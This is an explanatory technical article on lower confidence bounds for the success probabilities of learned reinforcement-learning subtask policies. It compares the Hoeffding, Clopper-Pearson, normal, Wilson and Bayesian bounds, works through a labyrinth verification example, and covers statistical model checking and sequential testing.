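# Estimating the success probability of learned subtasks with statistical confidence bounds

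## What is a subtask success probability, and why does an estimate need a bound?

A subtask success probability is the chance that a trained agent completes one part of a longer task, given that it starts that part from an allowed position. Most such agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and collects rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far. The policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights how often it will fail. Engineers therefore often split a long task into parts, train a policy for each part, and try to work out the reliability of the whole from the reliability of the parts. In practice, they estimate each part's reliability by running its policy many times and counting the successes.

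### Subtasks, rollouts and p

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a labyrinth, where an agent starts in the top left corner of a set of connected rooms and tries to reach the bottom left corner. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt. The agent must arrive safely with a probability of at least 0.95. Crossing a single room is a subtask.

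A subtask is defined by its entry conditions (the states from which the agent may begin it), its exit conditions (the states that count as finishing it), and its time limit (the number of steps the agent may take). The subtask succeeds if the agent reaches an exit condition in time. Without the time limit, an agent that wandered around a room forever would never count as having failed, and the whole task might never end.

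A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a subtask or task, scored as success or failure. The success probability, p, is the chance that a rollout succeeds, for a fixed policy and a fixed way of drawing starting states. More training changes the policy and so changes p. The starting states also affect p. In one version of the labyrinth, the agent rolls a ball, which may enter a room anywhere within half a metre of a given point, moving at up to half a metre per second. A slow ball in the middle of the doorway may well be easier to steer than a fast one at the edge, so a different mix of starting states can give a different p for the same policy.

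The environment is also random. In the grid version of the labyrinth, every action has a 10% chance of producing a different action's effect, so even a well-trained agent sometimes slides into the lava.

The required probability, p0, is the success probability that a task or subtask must be shown to reach. It is 0.95 for the labyrinth as a whole. Each subtask has its own p0, and the choice of these values connects the subtask requirements to the overall requirement.

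### From the parts to the whole

Neary and colleagues connect the two levels with a high-level model, a simplified map of the task. Its states are the junctions between subtasks (roughly the doorways in the labyrinth), and its actions are the subtask policies. Choosing a policy moves the model to the next junction with probability p0, the value assigned to that subtask, and otherwise to a permanent failure state. A meta-policy decides which subtask to attempt at each junction. For a fixed route, the model's probability of reaching the goal is the product of the p0 values along it.

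Their theorem relates the model to the real system. If every subtask's true chance of success, from each of its entry conditions, is at least the p0 in the model, then under any meta-policy the composed system completes the task with at least the model's predicted probability. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the framework to agents with only a partial view of their surroundings and supplied the full proof, which is by induction along a route. If the agent reaches a given doorway with at least the model's probability, and the next policy succeeds with at least its p0 from wherever the agent stands in that doorway, then the agent also reaches the next doorway with at least the model's probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes that end at the goal gives the result.

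This argument has two requirements. First, the exit conditions of one subtask must either lie wholly inside the entry conditions of another or not overlap them at all, so that no agent finishes a room in a spot where the next policy was never meant to start. Second, the lower bound on success must hold from every entry condition, which is stricter than requiring a good average. Because this bound applies whatever happened earlier, the theorem does not need to assume that the subtasks succeed independently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains why some such requirement is needed. Robot behaviours that are reliable one at a time can still fail in sequence, since success depends on how they interact.

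This approach appeals to engineers because it is modular. They can set a requirement for each subtask, use any policy that meets it, and replace that policy later without analysing the whole task again. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies this separation of requirement from policy to teams of agents.

In the labyrinth experiments, an optimiser set the requirements by finding the smallest p0 values under which some route reached the goal with probability 0.95. It first chose a short route straight down through the lava. Two of the four policies on that route needed success probabilities of about 0.97, and the other two needed to be almost perfect. The policy for the upper lava room had an estimated success rate of 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The optimiser then switched to a detour of five subtasks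 without lava, each of which required a success probability of 0.99.

### What a count leaves open

The theorem takes true lower bounds as its input, but nobody has them. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case success probability of a learned policy "cannot be known exactly", so they estimate it from rollouts. They put the point estimate into the model, which is the observed share of successes, s out of n, with no allowance for chance. In their 2021 text, they remark that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random outcomes, could supply a high-confidence range. In the 2023 text, they drop the remark and call the estimates "rough".

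They defend the shortcut by arguing that rough estimates are good enough for high-level decisions, such as which policy to train next. That seems right, since misjudging a room wastes some training time, and in their experiments the model's predictions closely matched the measured success of the composed system. Verification, however, needs a lower bound, and a point estimate is a poor substitute because the observed share of successes is about as likely to be above the true p as below it. This weakness is clearest in their transfer experiment, where they assembled previously trained policies for a new labyrinth and declared the 0.95 requirement met from the subtask estimates alone, without taking a single step there.

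The usual way to estimate how far an observed success rate can stray from the true probability is to model each rollout as a Bernoulli trial, like the toss of a biased coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. This is current practice in robotics. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), for instance, treats every robot rollout as an independent Bernoulli trial. The model requires that rollouts not influence one another and that p stay the same throughout. It requires no knowledge of the network or the physics, so it suits learned policies.

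Tossing such a coin a small number of times reveals less than people tend to expect. *CEDAR* (2026) reports several agents that completed a Minecraft task in 25 attempts out of 25, and the matching 95% interval for p runs from 0.863 to 1. For 20 out of 20, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2%. These are perfect scores, and they are compatible with a policy that fails one time in eight. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty of a 10-episode test at about 19 percentage points either way for a policy near 0.9, and still at 6 points for 100 episodes. Yet robotics papers commonly rest on fewer than 50 rollouts, according to Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*

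### Two different probabilities

The remedy is to replace the point estimate with a lower confidence bound, L, computed from the rollouts. If the whole set of rollouts were repeated many times and L recomputed each time, L would exceed the true p in at most a fraction α of the repetitions. The confidence level is 1 − α, so α = 0.05 means 95% confidence.

A statement such as "this policy succeeds with probability at least 0.97, at 95% confidence" therefore contains two different probabilities. The 0.97 describes the policy, which should succeed at least 97 times in 100 on average over many runs. The 95% describes the method used to arrive at the 0.97. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying systems component by component. Their imagined braking regulation requires a car to keep its distance in at least y% of cases, with z confidence. Meeting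 a higher y requires a better car, while meeting a higher z requires better evidence about the same car.

Repeated experiments show what the confidence level means. Suppose a large number of teams each run the same policy 100 times, and its true p is 0.97. Most will count between 94 and 100 successes. Each team converts its count into an L by the same standard method. A team with 99 successes gets L = 0.953, which is correct because p is higher. A team with 100 successes gets L = 0.9705, which is wrong because it is slightly above p. A policy with p = 0.97 succeeds in all 100 runs 4.8% of the time, so about that share of the teams get a wrong bound, which is within the 5% that the method allows.

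The teams that are wrong are exactly the ones with flawless records, and they can't detect the error from their data. No team can say that its own L has a 95% chance of being correct, because L is either below p or above it. The 95% applies to the procedure across all the teams. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call this misreading of the 95% the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". They quote Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, on whether the 95% can be attached to a particular computed interval: "The answer is obviously in the negative."

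This distinction has practical consequences. Suppose a developer tests a thousand policies that all fall slightly short of p0. A 95% method may pass up to about fifty of them without violating its guarantee, and every policy that passes is inadequate. The developer wants to know how many of the approved policies are good, but that also depends on how many good ones were tested, which the confidence level doesn't measure.

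This misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret such results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026). In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made practically no difference. Critics later objected to the questionnaire's wording, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but other studies in the review also found large shares of wrong answers.

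Bayesian statistics can give a probability for one particular policy, but the answer depends partly on what is assumed about p before the first rollout. *Memory Without Curation* takes this approach and assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The right starting assumption is hard to choose for a policy that someone has trained for weeks to succeed. Confidence bounds don't need one, but they still depend on the coin-toss assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% holds only if everything assumed in the calculation is correct.

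### Why the bound is one-sided

Scientific results usually come with a two-sided interval, which has a lower and an upper limit, but a subtask requirement needs only the lower limit. The theorem applies as long as p is at least the value in the model. An underestimate may lead the developer to spend money on more rollouts or on retraining a policy that was already good enough, but it cannot make a false task-level claim look true.

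So the rule for a subtask is to accept the policy if L is at least p0. Dropping the upper limit also gives a higher lower bound from the same data. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% risk of error on each side, so 25 successes in 25 trials give a lower bound of 0.863. Putting the whole 5% on the lower side raises that bound to 0.887.

If L falls below p0, the rollouts have not shown that the policy is good enough, but they have not shown that it is bad either. For example, the 25 perfect runs would not show that the policy meets a requirement of 0.99, although it may well do so. An upper bound is useful when a developer wants to give up on a policy, as the labyrinth optimiser did with the lava room. Giving up on a policy by mistake rules out a usable route but does not invalidate the safety claim.

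A lower bound can also be correct but useless, as L = 0 always is. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask for tightness as well as confidence, meaning that L should tend to be close to p. They note that improving either takes more rollouts.

### Five subtasks at 0.99

The detour through the labyrinth shows how close L has to be to the true success probability. Five subtasks that each succeed with probability 0.99 give 0.99⁵ = 0.951, and the task requires 0.95. If all five have the same probability, it must be at least 0.9898 to meet that requirement, which leaves a margin of about 0.0002 below 0.99. With the 300 rollouts per estimate that Neary and colleagues used, one extra success or failure moves the point estimate by 0.0033, about sixteen times that margin.

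The table lists the true p of five equally good policies and the chance that any one of them succeeds in all 100 rollouts.

| True p of each subtask | Chance of 100 successes in 100 rollouts | Probability that all five subtasks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.951 |
| 0.98 | 13% | 0.904 |
| 0.97 | 5% | 0.859 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 0.774 |

A policy with a success probability of 0.98 will succeed in all 100 rollouts of a test about one time in eight. Combining one such policy with four at 0.99 lowers the task's success probability to 0.941, below the requirement. Lower bounds guard against this, but they require many rollouts. If all five policies succeed in 100 out of 100 rollouts, each has a lower bound of L = 0.9705, and the product of the five bounds is only 0.86. Allowing for the fact that all five bounds must be correct at once would lower it further.

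## How is a lower bound computed from a count of successes?

The bound L = 0.9705 for 100 successes in 100 rollouts comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Other methods give different values of L for the same count, some lower than they need to be and some higher than the data justify.

Two examples, each with 300 rollouts and a 95% confidence level (α = 0.05), show the differences. Neary and colleagues also ran 300 rollouts for each of their estimates. The policy succeeds 285 times in the first example, which gives a point estimate p̂ of 0.95, and all 300 times in the second.

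For a given p and n, a method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which its bound is correct. The method is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − α for every p. Every guarantee below assumes that rollouts are independent, that p is constant, and that the developer fixed the number of rollouts in advance rather than stopping once the count looked good.

### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest sound bound subtracts a fixed allowance from the point estimate:

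L = p̂ − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

With α = 0.05 and n = 300, the allowance is √(2.996/600) = 0.071. The bound is therefore 0.879 for 285 successes and 0.929 for 300.

L is too high only when p̂ exceeds p by more than the allowance, so the proof bounds the probability that p̂ exceeds p by at least some amount ε. Let S be the number of successes in n rollouts, with average np, and let t be any positive number. If p̂ exceeds p by at least ε, then e^(t(S − np)) is at least e^(tnε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c, so the probability of this overshoot is at most the average of e^(t(S − np)) divided by e^(tnε). Since the rollouts are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per rollout, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(t²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε).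 This bound is smallest when t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Setting it equal to α and solving for ε gives the allowance.

Okamoto proved the inequality for success counts in 1959, and Hoeffding extended it in 1963 to any independent quantities with a known range. Researchers in statistical model checking, who check a formally stated property of a random system by simulating it many times, often name the bound after Okamoto. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods of the field's software. Of the eight surveyed tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five use a sound method by default, and three of those five use Okamoto's bound.

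Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities because it allows for the largest possible variance, whatever the data look like. The variance of a single rollout is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/4. This maximum is the source of the 8 in the proof. At p = 0.95 the variance is only 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum, but the inequality makes the same allowance. With 300 rollouts, L cannot exceed 0.929 even if every rollout succeeds, which is below the 0.99 that the detour through the labyrinth needs from each room.

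### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson used the binomial distribution directly, which gives the exact probability of every count for a given p. Their method identifies the values of p that the observed count makes implausible.

Take the 285 successes and try candidate values. If p were 0.90, the policy would average 270 successes, and a count of 285 or more would turn up well under 1% of the time. If p were 0.94, it would turn up more than a quarter of the time. Somewhere between these two candidates the chance is exactly 5%, and that value is the bound. In general, L is the solution of

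P(at least s successes in n rollouts, if p = L) = α

and L = 0 when s = 0. For 285 successes the solution is 0.924. A statistician would call this inverting a test, because L marks the point below which a one-sided binomial test at level α rejects every candidate.

The lower bound L exceeds the true success probability p with probability below α. The chance of reaching any given count rises with the success probability, so L can exceed p only if the policy had a probability below α of reaching or exceeding the observed count. Let s* be the smallest count that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability below α. The bound is wrong exactly when the policy succeeds s* or more times, and by the definition of s* this happens with probability below α.

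The solution is also a quantile of a beta distribution, one of a two-parameter family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, so a computer can find it without searching through candidates. If we draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and count each number that is at most p as a success, then at least s successes occur exactly when the s-th smallest number is at most p. The s-th smallest number follows a Beta(s, n − s + 1) distribution, so L is the value below which that distribution has probability α. Most statistical software can compute this in one line. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) uses this form to certify learned policies from success counts.

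Textbooks often call the method "exact", but *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) calls this name slightly misleading, because the coverage is above the stated level for many values of p. The number of successes is always a whole number, so the risk of error changes in jumps and is usually below α. For example, at a nominal confidence level of 95%, the risk is zero for a policy with p = 0.98 and 100 rollouts, because the highest possible bound, obtained when every rollout succeeds, is 0.9705.

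Although Clopper-Pearson is conservative, no sound method can give a higher one-sided lower bound L from the same data, provided the method never lowers L when the count rises. Suppose a rival method gives a higher L for some count s, and consider a policy whose p lies between the two bounds. Since p is above the Clopper-Pearson bound, the policy gets s or more successes with probability greater than α, and whenever it does, the rival's bound is above p. The rival is therefore unsound. A quick way to check a proposed method of this kind is to see whether it ever gives a higher bound than Clopper-Pearson from the same data.

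### A record without failures

If every rollout succeeds, the equation for L has only one term. A policy with success probability L succeeds n times in a row with probability Lⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

L = α^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.887 for 25 flawless rollouts, 0.9705 for 100, and 0.990 for 300. For large n, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n because ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

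Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.929 for the same 300 successes, which allows a failure rate seven times as high as the Clopper-Pearson bound does. This ratio grows with more data, because four times as many rollouts, all successful, reduce the gap between the bound and 1 to about a quarter for Clopper-Pearson but only to half for Hoeffding.

The bound is sensitive to the first failure. With 299 successes in 300 it falls from 0.990 to 0.984.

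Applied to failures, the same formula gives an upper bound on the success probability when a record has no successes. *REIN* (2026), which concerns language models that learn to recognise questions they can't answer, uses it to interpret groups of K sampled answers that are all wrong. At 95% confidence, the chance of a correct answer is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/K). This bound is 4.57% for 64 answers but 31.23% for 8, so eight wrong answers out of eight are compatible with a model that gets the question right three times in ten.

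### The textbook interval and the bootstrap

Introductory courses teach a different formula, which statisticians call the normal or Wald interval. Its one-sided version at 95% confidence is

L = p̂ − 1.645 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The normal bound relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. For 285 successes it gives 0.929, slightly higher than the Clopper-Pearson value of 0.924. That difference is enough to make it unsound by the check above, because a policy with p = 0.929 scores 285 or more about 9% of the time, and the normal bound exceeds p each time.

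The formula fails when all 300 trials succeed. With p̂ = 1 the square root is zero, so L = 1, and the developer appears to have shown at 95% confidence that the policy never fails. Good policies often produce flawless records. One with p = 0.997 succeeds in all 300 trials with probability 41%, so for that policy L exceeds p at least 41% of the time.

The formula is flawed because it estimates the spread of the data from p̂, which may itself be too high. A lucky run raises p̂ and also shrinks the margin subtracted from it.

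The bootstrap has the same weakness when every rollout succeeds. To estimate uncertainty, a computer draws 300 outcomes at random from the 300 recorded ones, allowing repeats, calculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting rates gives the interval. For 285 successes, the lower bound is roughly 0.93, close to that of the normal formula. But if all 300 rollouts succeed, every resample also consists of 300 successes, so the interval has zero width however many resamples the computer draws.

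*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of language-model agents, compares pairs of agent policies on groups of tasks. Where two policies never differ, the bootstrap interval for their difference has zero width. The paper correctly warns that this "does not establish equivalence" and uses the zero-failure formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as an upper bound on how often the policies might differ.

Budde and colleagues plotted coverage against p for two-sided 90% intervals with n = 50. The normal interval's coverage falls below 90% for many values of p. The coverage of the Okamoto and Clopper-Pearson intervals never does, though Okamoto's is far above 90%. For a good policy with p = 0.98, the binomial distribution implies that the normal interval contains the true value in only 63% of repetitions, mainly because all 50 trials succeed 36% of the time, which yields the interval from 1 to 1. The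 Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value in 98% of repetitions. Okamoto's practically always does, since it extends 17 percentage points on either side of p̂.

### Wilson, Agresti-Coull and average coverage

Two improvements on the textbook formula are popular. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but evaluates the spread at each candidate p instead of at p̂. Its lower end is the smaller solution of

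(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p) / n

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. The Agresti-Coull interval adds z²/2 imaginary successes and z²/2 imaginary failures to the data and then applies the normal formula, so p̂ is never exactly 1. Neither interval collapses. For n successes in n rollouts, the Wilson bound is n/(n + z²), or 0.991 for n = 300.

| Method | L for 285 of 300 | L for 300 of 300 | Sound? |
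|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding (Okamoto) | 0.879 | 0.929 | Yes |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.924 | 0.990 | Yes |
| Normal | 0.929 | 1.000 | No |
| Wilson | 0.925 | 0.991 | No |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.925 | 0.989 | No |

The Wilson and Agresti-Coull bounds are close to Clopper-Pearson in both examples, but Wilson is slightly too high in both and Agresti-Coull is slightly too high in the first. A policy with p = 0.991 succeeds in all 300 rollouts 6.6% of the time, and the Wilson bound is then slightly above p, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

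An excess of that size seems harmless, and many statisticians knowingly accept it. Agresti and Coull proposed their interval in a 1998 paper titled *Approximate is better than "exact" for interval estimation of binomial proportions*. In a widely cited 2001 comparison, Brown, Cai and DasGupta judged Clopper-Pearson too conservative unless guaranteed coverage is required. They recommended Wilson or a Bayesian interval for small samples and Agresti-Coull for larger ones. The coverage of these intervals varies above and below the nominal level as p changes, but its average over all p is close to that level. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below the nominal level, so its two-sided intervals are longer than an average coverage of 95% requires.

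This preference is sensible for someone who reports many success rates and wants the intervals to be about right overall. Robot researchers often follow it. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (2026) cites Brown and his co-authors for its Wilson intervals, which it computes from 300 rollouts per condition. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the two-sided Wilson interval for every possible number of successes in 10 trials. For ten successes, the Wilson interval runs from 0.72 to 1, while the Clopper-Pearson interval would start at 0.69.

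But coverage averaged over all p is a poor guarantee for subtask verification, because the range from 0.95 to 1, where every policy worth certifying lies, gets only 5% of the weight. A method could have low coverage in that range and offset this with high coverage for policies that nobody would deploy. Budde and colleagues therefore require the stated coverage at every p, and by that definition they classify the normal, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals as unsound.

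This difference in standards also explains an apparent conflict in the literature. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small test sets for language models and compared several intervals at 100 confidence levels from 0.8 to 0.995. For small samples, intervals based on the central limit theorem had coverage below the nominal level, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals reached it. A method can reach the nominal level across a range of simulated success probabilities and still fall below it at particular ones.

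The Wilson interval with continuity correction is in dispute. The correction widens the interval to make up for approximating whole-number counts by a smooth curve. Meggendorfer and two colleagues stated as a theorem that this version is sound. The three later wrote a paper with Budde and Hartmanns that reports insufficient coverage at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Their statistical model checker, MODES, used the corrected Wilson interval by default in version 3.1.273 and had switched to Clopper-Pearson by version 3.1.281. The switch seems right for a subtask that must succeed 99% of the time, because they found that coverage fell short when confidence was high and p was close to 1.

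### Beta posteriors

Recent robot-policy papers often report a Bayesian posterior for p, which looks like a confidence bound but has a different meaning. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally plausible. After s successes in n rollouts, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) posterior. The paper shows the posterior as a violin plot, which is widest at the most plausible values of p. *WarmPrior* (2026), *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) and *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) use the same posterior.

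For 285 successes in 300 trials, the posterior is Beta(286, 16), with a mean of 0.947 and a 95% probability that p is at least 0.924. For 300 successes, the posterior mean is 0.997, with a 95% probability that p is at least 0.990. Unlike the bootstrap distribution, the posterior still has some width when every trial succeeds, because the prior gives some probability to values of p below 1.

These values match the Clopper-Pearson values up to rounding. The 5% point of Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) is the Clopper-Pearson bound for s + 1 successes in n + 1 rollouts, so a uniform prior has the same effect on the lower bound as one extra success. This hardly matters with 300 rollouts. With 10 successes in 10 rollouts, it raises the bound from 0.741 to 0.762, and a policy with p = 0.76 would then receive a bound above its true value 6.4% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. The posterior bound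 is therefore not a sound confidence bound, although the difference shrinks quickly as n grows.

The posterior bound still has a different meaning. Its 95% is a probability about this particular policy, but it depends on the prior. If each policy's p were drawn from a uniform distribution, 95% of the posterior bounds would be correct across all the policies drawn. This is average coverage weighted by the prior, so the share of correct bounds can be higher or lower among policies with the same fixed p.

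The choice of prior can change the bound considerably when every rollout succeeds. The usual alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which is also a standard "uninformative" choice but puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1. It gives p > 0.99 an initial probability of 6.4%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. After the same 300 successes in 300 rollouts, it produces a lower bound of 0.994 instead of 0.990, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.6%. A policy with p = 0.9935 has a 14% chance of succeeding in all 300 rollouts, in which case the Jeffreys bound would be too high.

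Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for the general systems they study, though they accept the approach where a prior is known. A developer with years of records on similar policies might know one, but for a newly trained policy a sound confidence bound is easier to defend.

The smooth shape of a posterior can also make it seem to include more uncertainty than it does. For each policy, *WarmPrior* pools 600 rollouts, 200 from each of three separately trained versions, and notes that the result describes the pooled success rate and hides the variation between versions. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* similarly notes that its posteriors describe the policies tested and leave out differences between training runs and the effect of choosing which saved version of a policy to test. A Clopper-Pearson bound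 computed from the same rollouts would also leave out these sources of uncertainty.

### Bounds for graded scores

Some evaluations record a score, such as the share of a task completed or the total reward, instead of whether a subtask succeeded. The quantity of interest is then the average score, and the Clopper-Pearson bound no longer applies because the distribution of scores is unknown. Three sound methods remain, all of which require some limit on the possible scores.

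Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between known limits a and b. The allowance for such a score is b − a times the allowance for a success rate.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one at any point. To get a lower bound on the average, the analyst replaces the highest scores, a fraction √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of the total, with the lowest possible score a. With 300 rollouts at 95% confidence, that means replacing the top 24. The method works well when few scores are close to the upper limit, and a lower bound doesn't require an upper limit. Budde and colleagues recommend the method when the number of runs is fixed. On 44 benchmark problems, with 500,000 runs each, its two-sided intervals were narrower than Hoeffding's by an average factor of 1.72.

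The empirical Bernstein bound measures the variance V of the scores and adjusts its allowance accordingly:

L = average − √( 2V ln(2/α) / n ) − 7(b − a) ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

The last term guards against a measured variance that is too small by chance, a protection the normal formula lacks. Schnitzer and colleagues use this bound for simulated running and walking robots with total rewards between 0 and 1,000, and use Clopper-Pearson for tasks that either succeed or fail.

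If all 300 rollouts score 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's lower bound on the average is 0.529, DKW's is 0.552 and empirical Bernstein's is 0.571. The ranking depends on the data, and anyone who computes all three and reports the highest loses the confidence guarantee. None of them is a good substitute for Clopper-Pearson when the outcomes are successes and failures. If the 285 successes are scored 1 and the 15 failures 0, empirical Bernstein gives 0.887, well below the Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.924.

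The normal interval is no more reliable for graded scores than for success counts. Budde and colleagues tested it on a small model where the whole average comes from a large reward that occurs about once in a thousand runs. In most experiments of 500 runs, the reward never occurred, so the interval had zero width around the wrong value. The nominal 95% interval contained the true average in about 39% of experiments.

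## What does statistical model checking add, and may sampling stop once the answer looks clear?

The Clopper-Pearson method starts from a finished count of successes, so the developer must already have decided what counts as a success and when to stop running the policy. Statistical model checking defines success with a formula and offers several stopping rules, but some of the most widely used rules break the confidence guarantee.

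### From a formula to a verdict

Ordinary model checking uses a complete map of a random system's states to calculate the probability that a property holds. That map grows exponentially with the number of components, so the calculation becomes infeasible for large systems. In the early 2000s, Younes and Simmons, and separately Hérault and co-authors, proposed simulating the system instead and drawing a statistical conclusion from the runs.

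In statistical model checking, the user supplies a simulator and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. A program checks each simulated run against the property and records 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. A statistical method then computes a verdict from these results.

Ngo and Legay (2016), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, use a logic in which every temporal operator carries a time limit. Its basic operator is "until", written U. For a lava room in the labyrinth with a limit of 200 steps, the property could be

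(not lava) U≤200 exit

A run satisfies this formula, and the subtask succeeds, if the agent reaches the exit within 200 steps and touches no lava before then. "Eventually within T steps" and "always during T steps" can both be defined using "until". Nesting them allows finer requirements, such as requiring a ball that rolls close to the lava to be clear of it again within five steps.

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that the method only requires being able to run the system, and that many runs can go in parallel. But chance or a fixed rule must determine every choice during a run. If the model leaves open which action the agent takes, there is no single probability p to estimate. A trained policy avoids this problem by selecting an action in every state.

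Gros and colleagues built on this in 2020 with deep statistical model checking. They start from a formal model of the task that allows several actions in each state, and let the neural network choose among them during simulation. The checker treats the network as a black box. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the test case, a simplified version of the driving puzzle Racetrack, in which a car must reach the goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall. Gros and others later used the results to improve policies during training, and built the method into MoGym, a toolbox for training and verifying agents together.

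According to Mazouni and colleagues, the main limitation is that someone has to write the formal model in a format the checker can execute. For a robot, the verdict then applies to the model, and the real machine may behave differently.

In work from 2025 and 2026, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025), which cites the work of Gros and co-authors, addresses problems with several objectives, while other researchers have concentrated on the stopping rule to avoid unnecessary rollouts.

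### Estimating p, or deciding whether it is high enough

Statistical model checking began with two proposals. Hérault and co-authors estimated p to within a chosen margin, and Younes and Simmons tested whether p reaches a threshold. Checking whether a subtask meets its requirement p0 is a test of the second kind.

Deciding whether a policy's success probability p meets a threshold can take far fewer rollouts than estimating p. If a policy fails half the time, a handful of rollouts is enough to show that p is below 0.95, but too few to tell whether it is 0.45 or 0.55. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within one percentage point at 95% confidence may need 9,701 rollouts with Clopper-Pearson intervals, or 18,445 with the Hoeffding bound.

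Policies are hardest to judge when their success probability p is close to the threshold. A small change in p changes the chance of acceptance only slightly, so no test with a limited number of rollouts can almost always reject a policy at 0.9499 and almost always accept one at 0.9501. Statistical model checkers therefore use an indifference region, a range of p in which either verdict is acceptable. Outside this region, the test limits α, the chance of accepting a policy below it, and β, the chance of rejecting a policy above it.

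Ngo and Legay follow the usual practice of centring the region on the threshold, so for a requirement of p0 = 0.95 it might run from 0.93 to 0.97. This is awkward for a safety claim because the α guarantee then protects only against policies below 0.93, and a policy at 0.94 could pass much more often. Putting the lower end of the region at p0 solves this. With a region from 0.95 to 0.99, the test rarely accepts a policy below 0.95 and rarely rejects one above 0.99. A policy between those values meets the requirement but may still fail the test.

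The simplest such test fixes the number of rollouts and the maximum number of failures allowed. With α and β both at 5%, the binomial distribution gives 181 rollouts and at most four failures. If only α mattered, 59 rollouts with no failures would be enough, but that plan would reject a policy with p = 0.99 about 45% of the time.

### Wald's sequential test

A fixed plan wastes rollouts when the answer is obvious early. If the first five rollouts all fail, the remaining 176 can't change the verdict. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the developer check the results after every rollout and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

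The test compares two specific values of p, the ends of the indifference region. After s successes and f failures it computes how much more probable the results are at the upper end than at the lower end:

R = (0.99/0.95)^s × (0.01/0.05)^f

Each success multiplies R by 1.042 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so one failure cancels about 39 successes. The developer accepts the policy once R reaches (1 − β)/α, rejects it once R falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another rollout. With both error rates at 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19 (about 0.053). Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, and *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) gives the thresholds as logarithms.

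Suppose a policy succeeds 30 times, fails once and then succeeds every time.

| Rollout | Successes | Failures | R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 3.4 | continue |
| 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.69 | continue |
| 61 | 60 | 1 | 2.4 | continue |
| 91 | 90 | 1 | 8.2 | continue |
| 111 | 110 | 1 | 18.7 | continue |
| 112 | 111 | 1 | 19.5 | accept |

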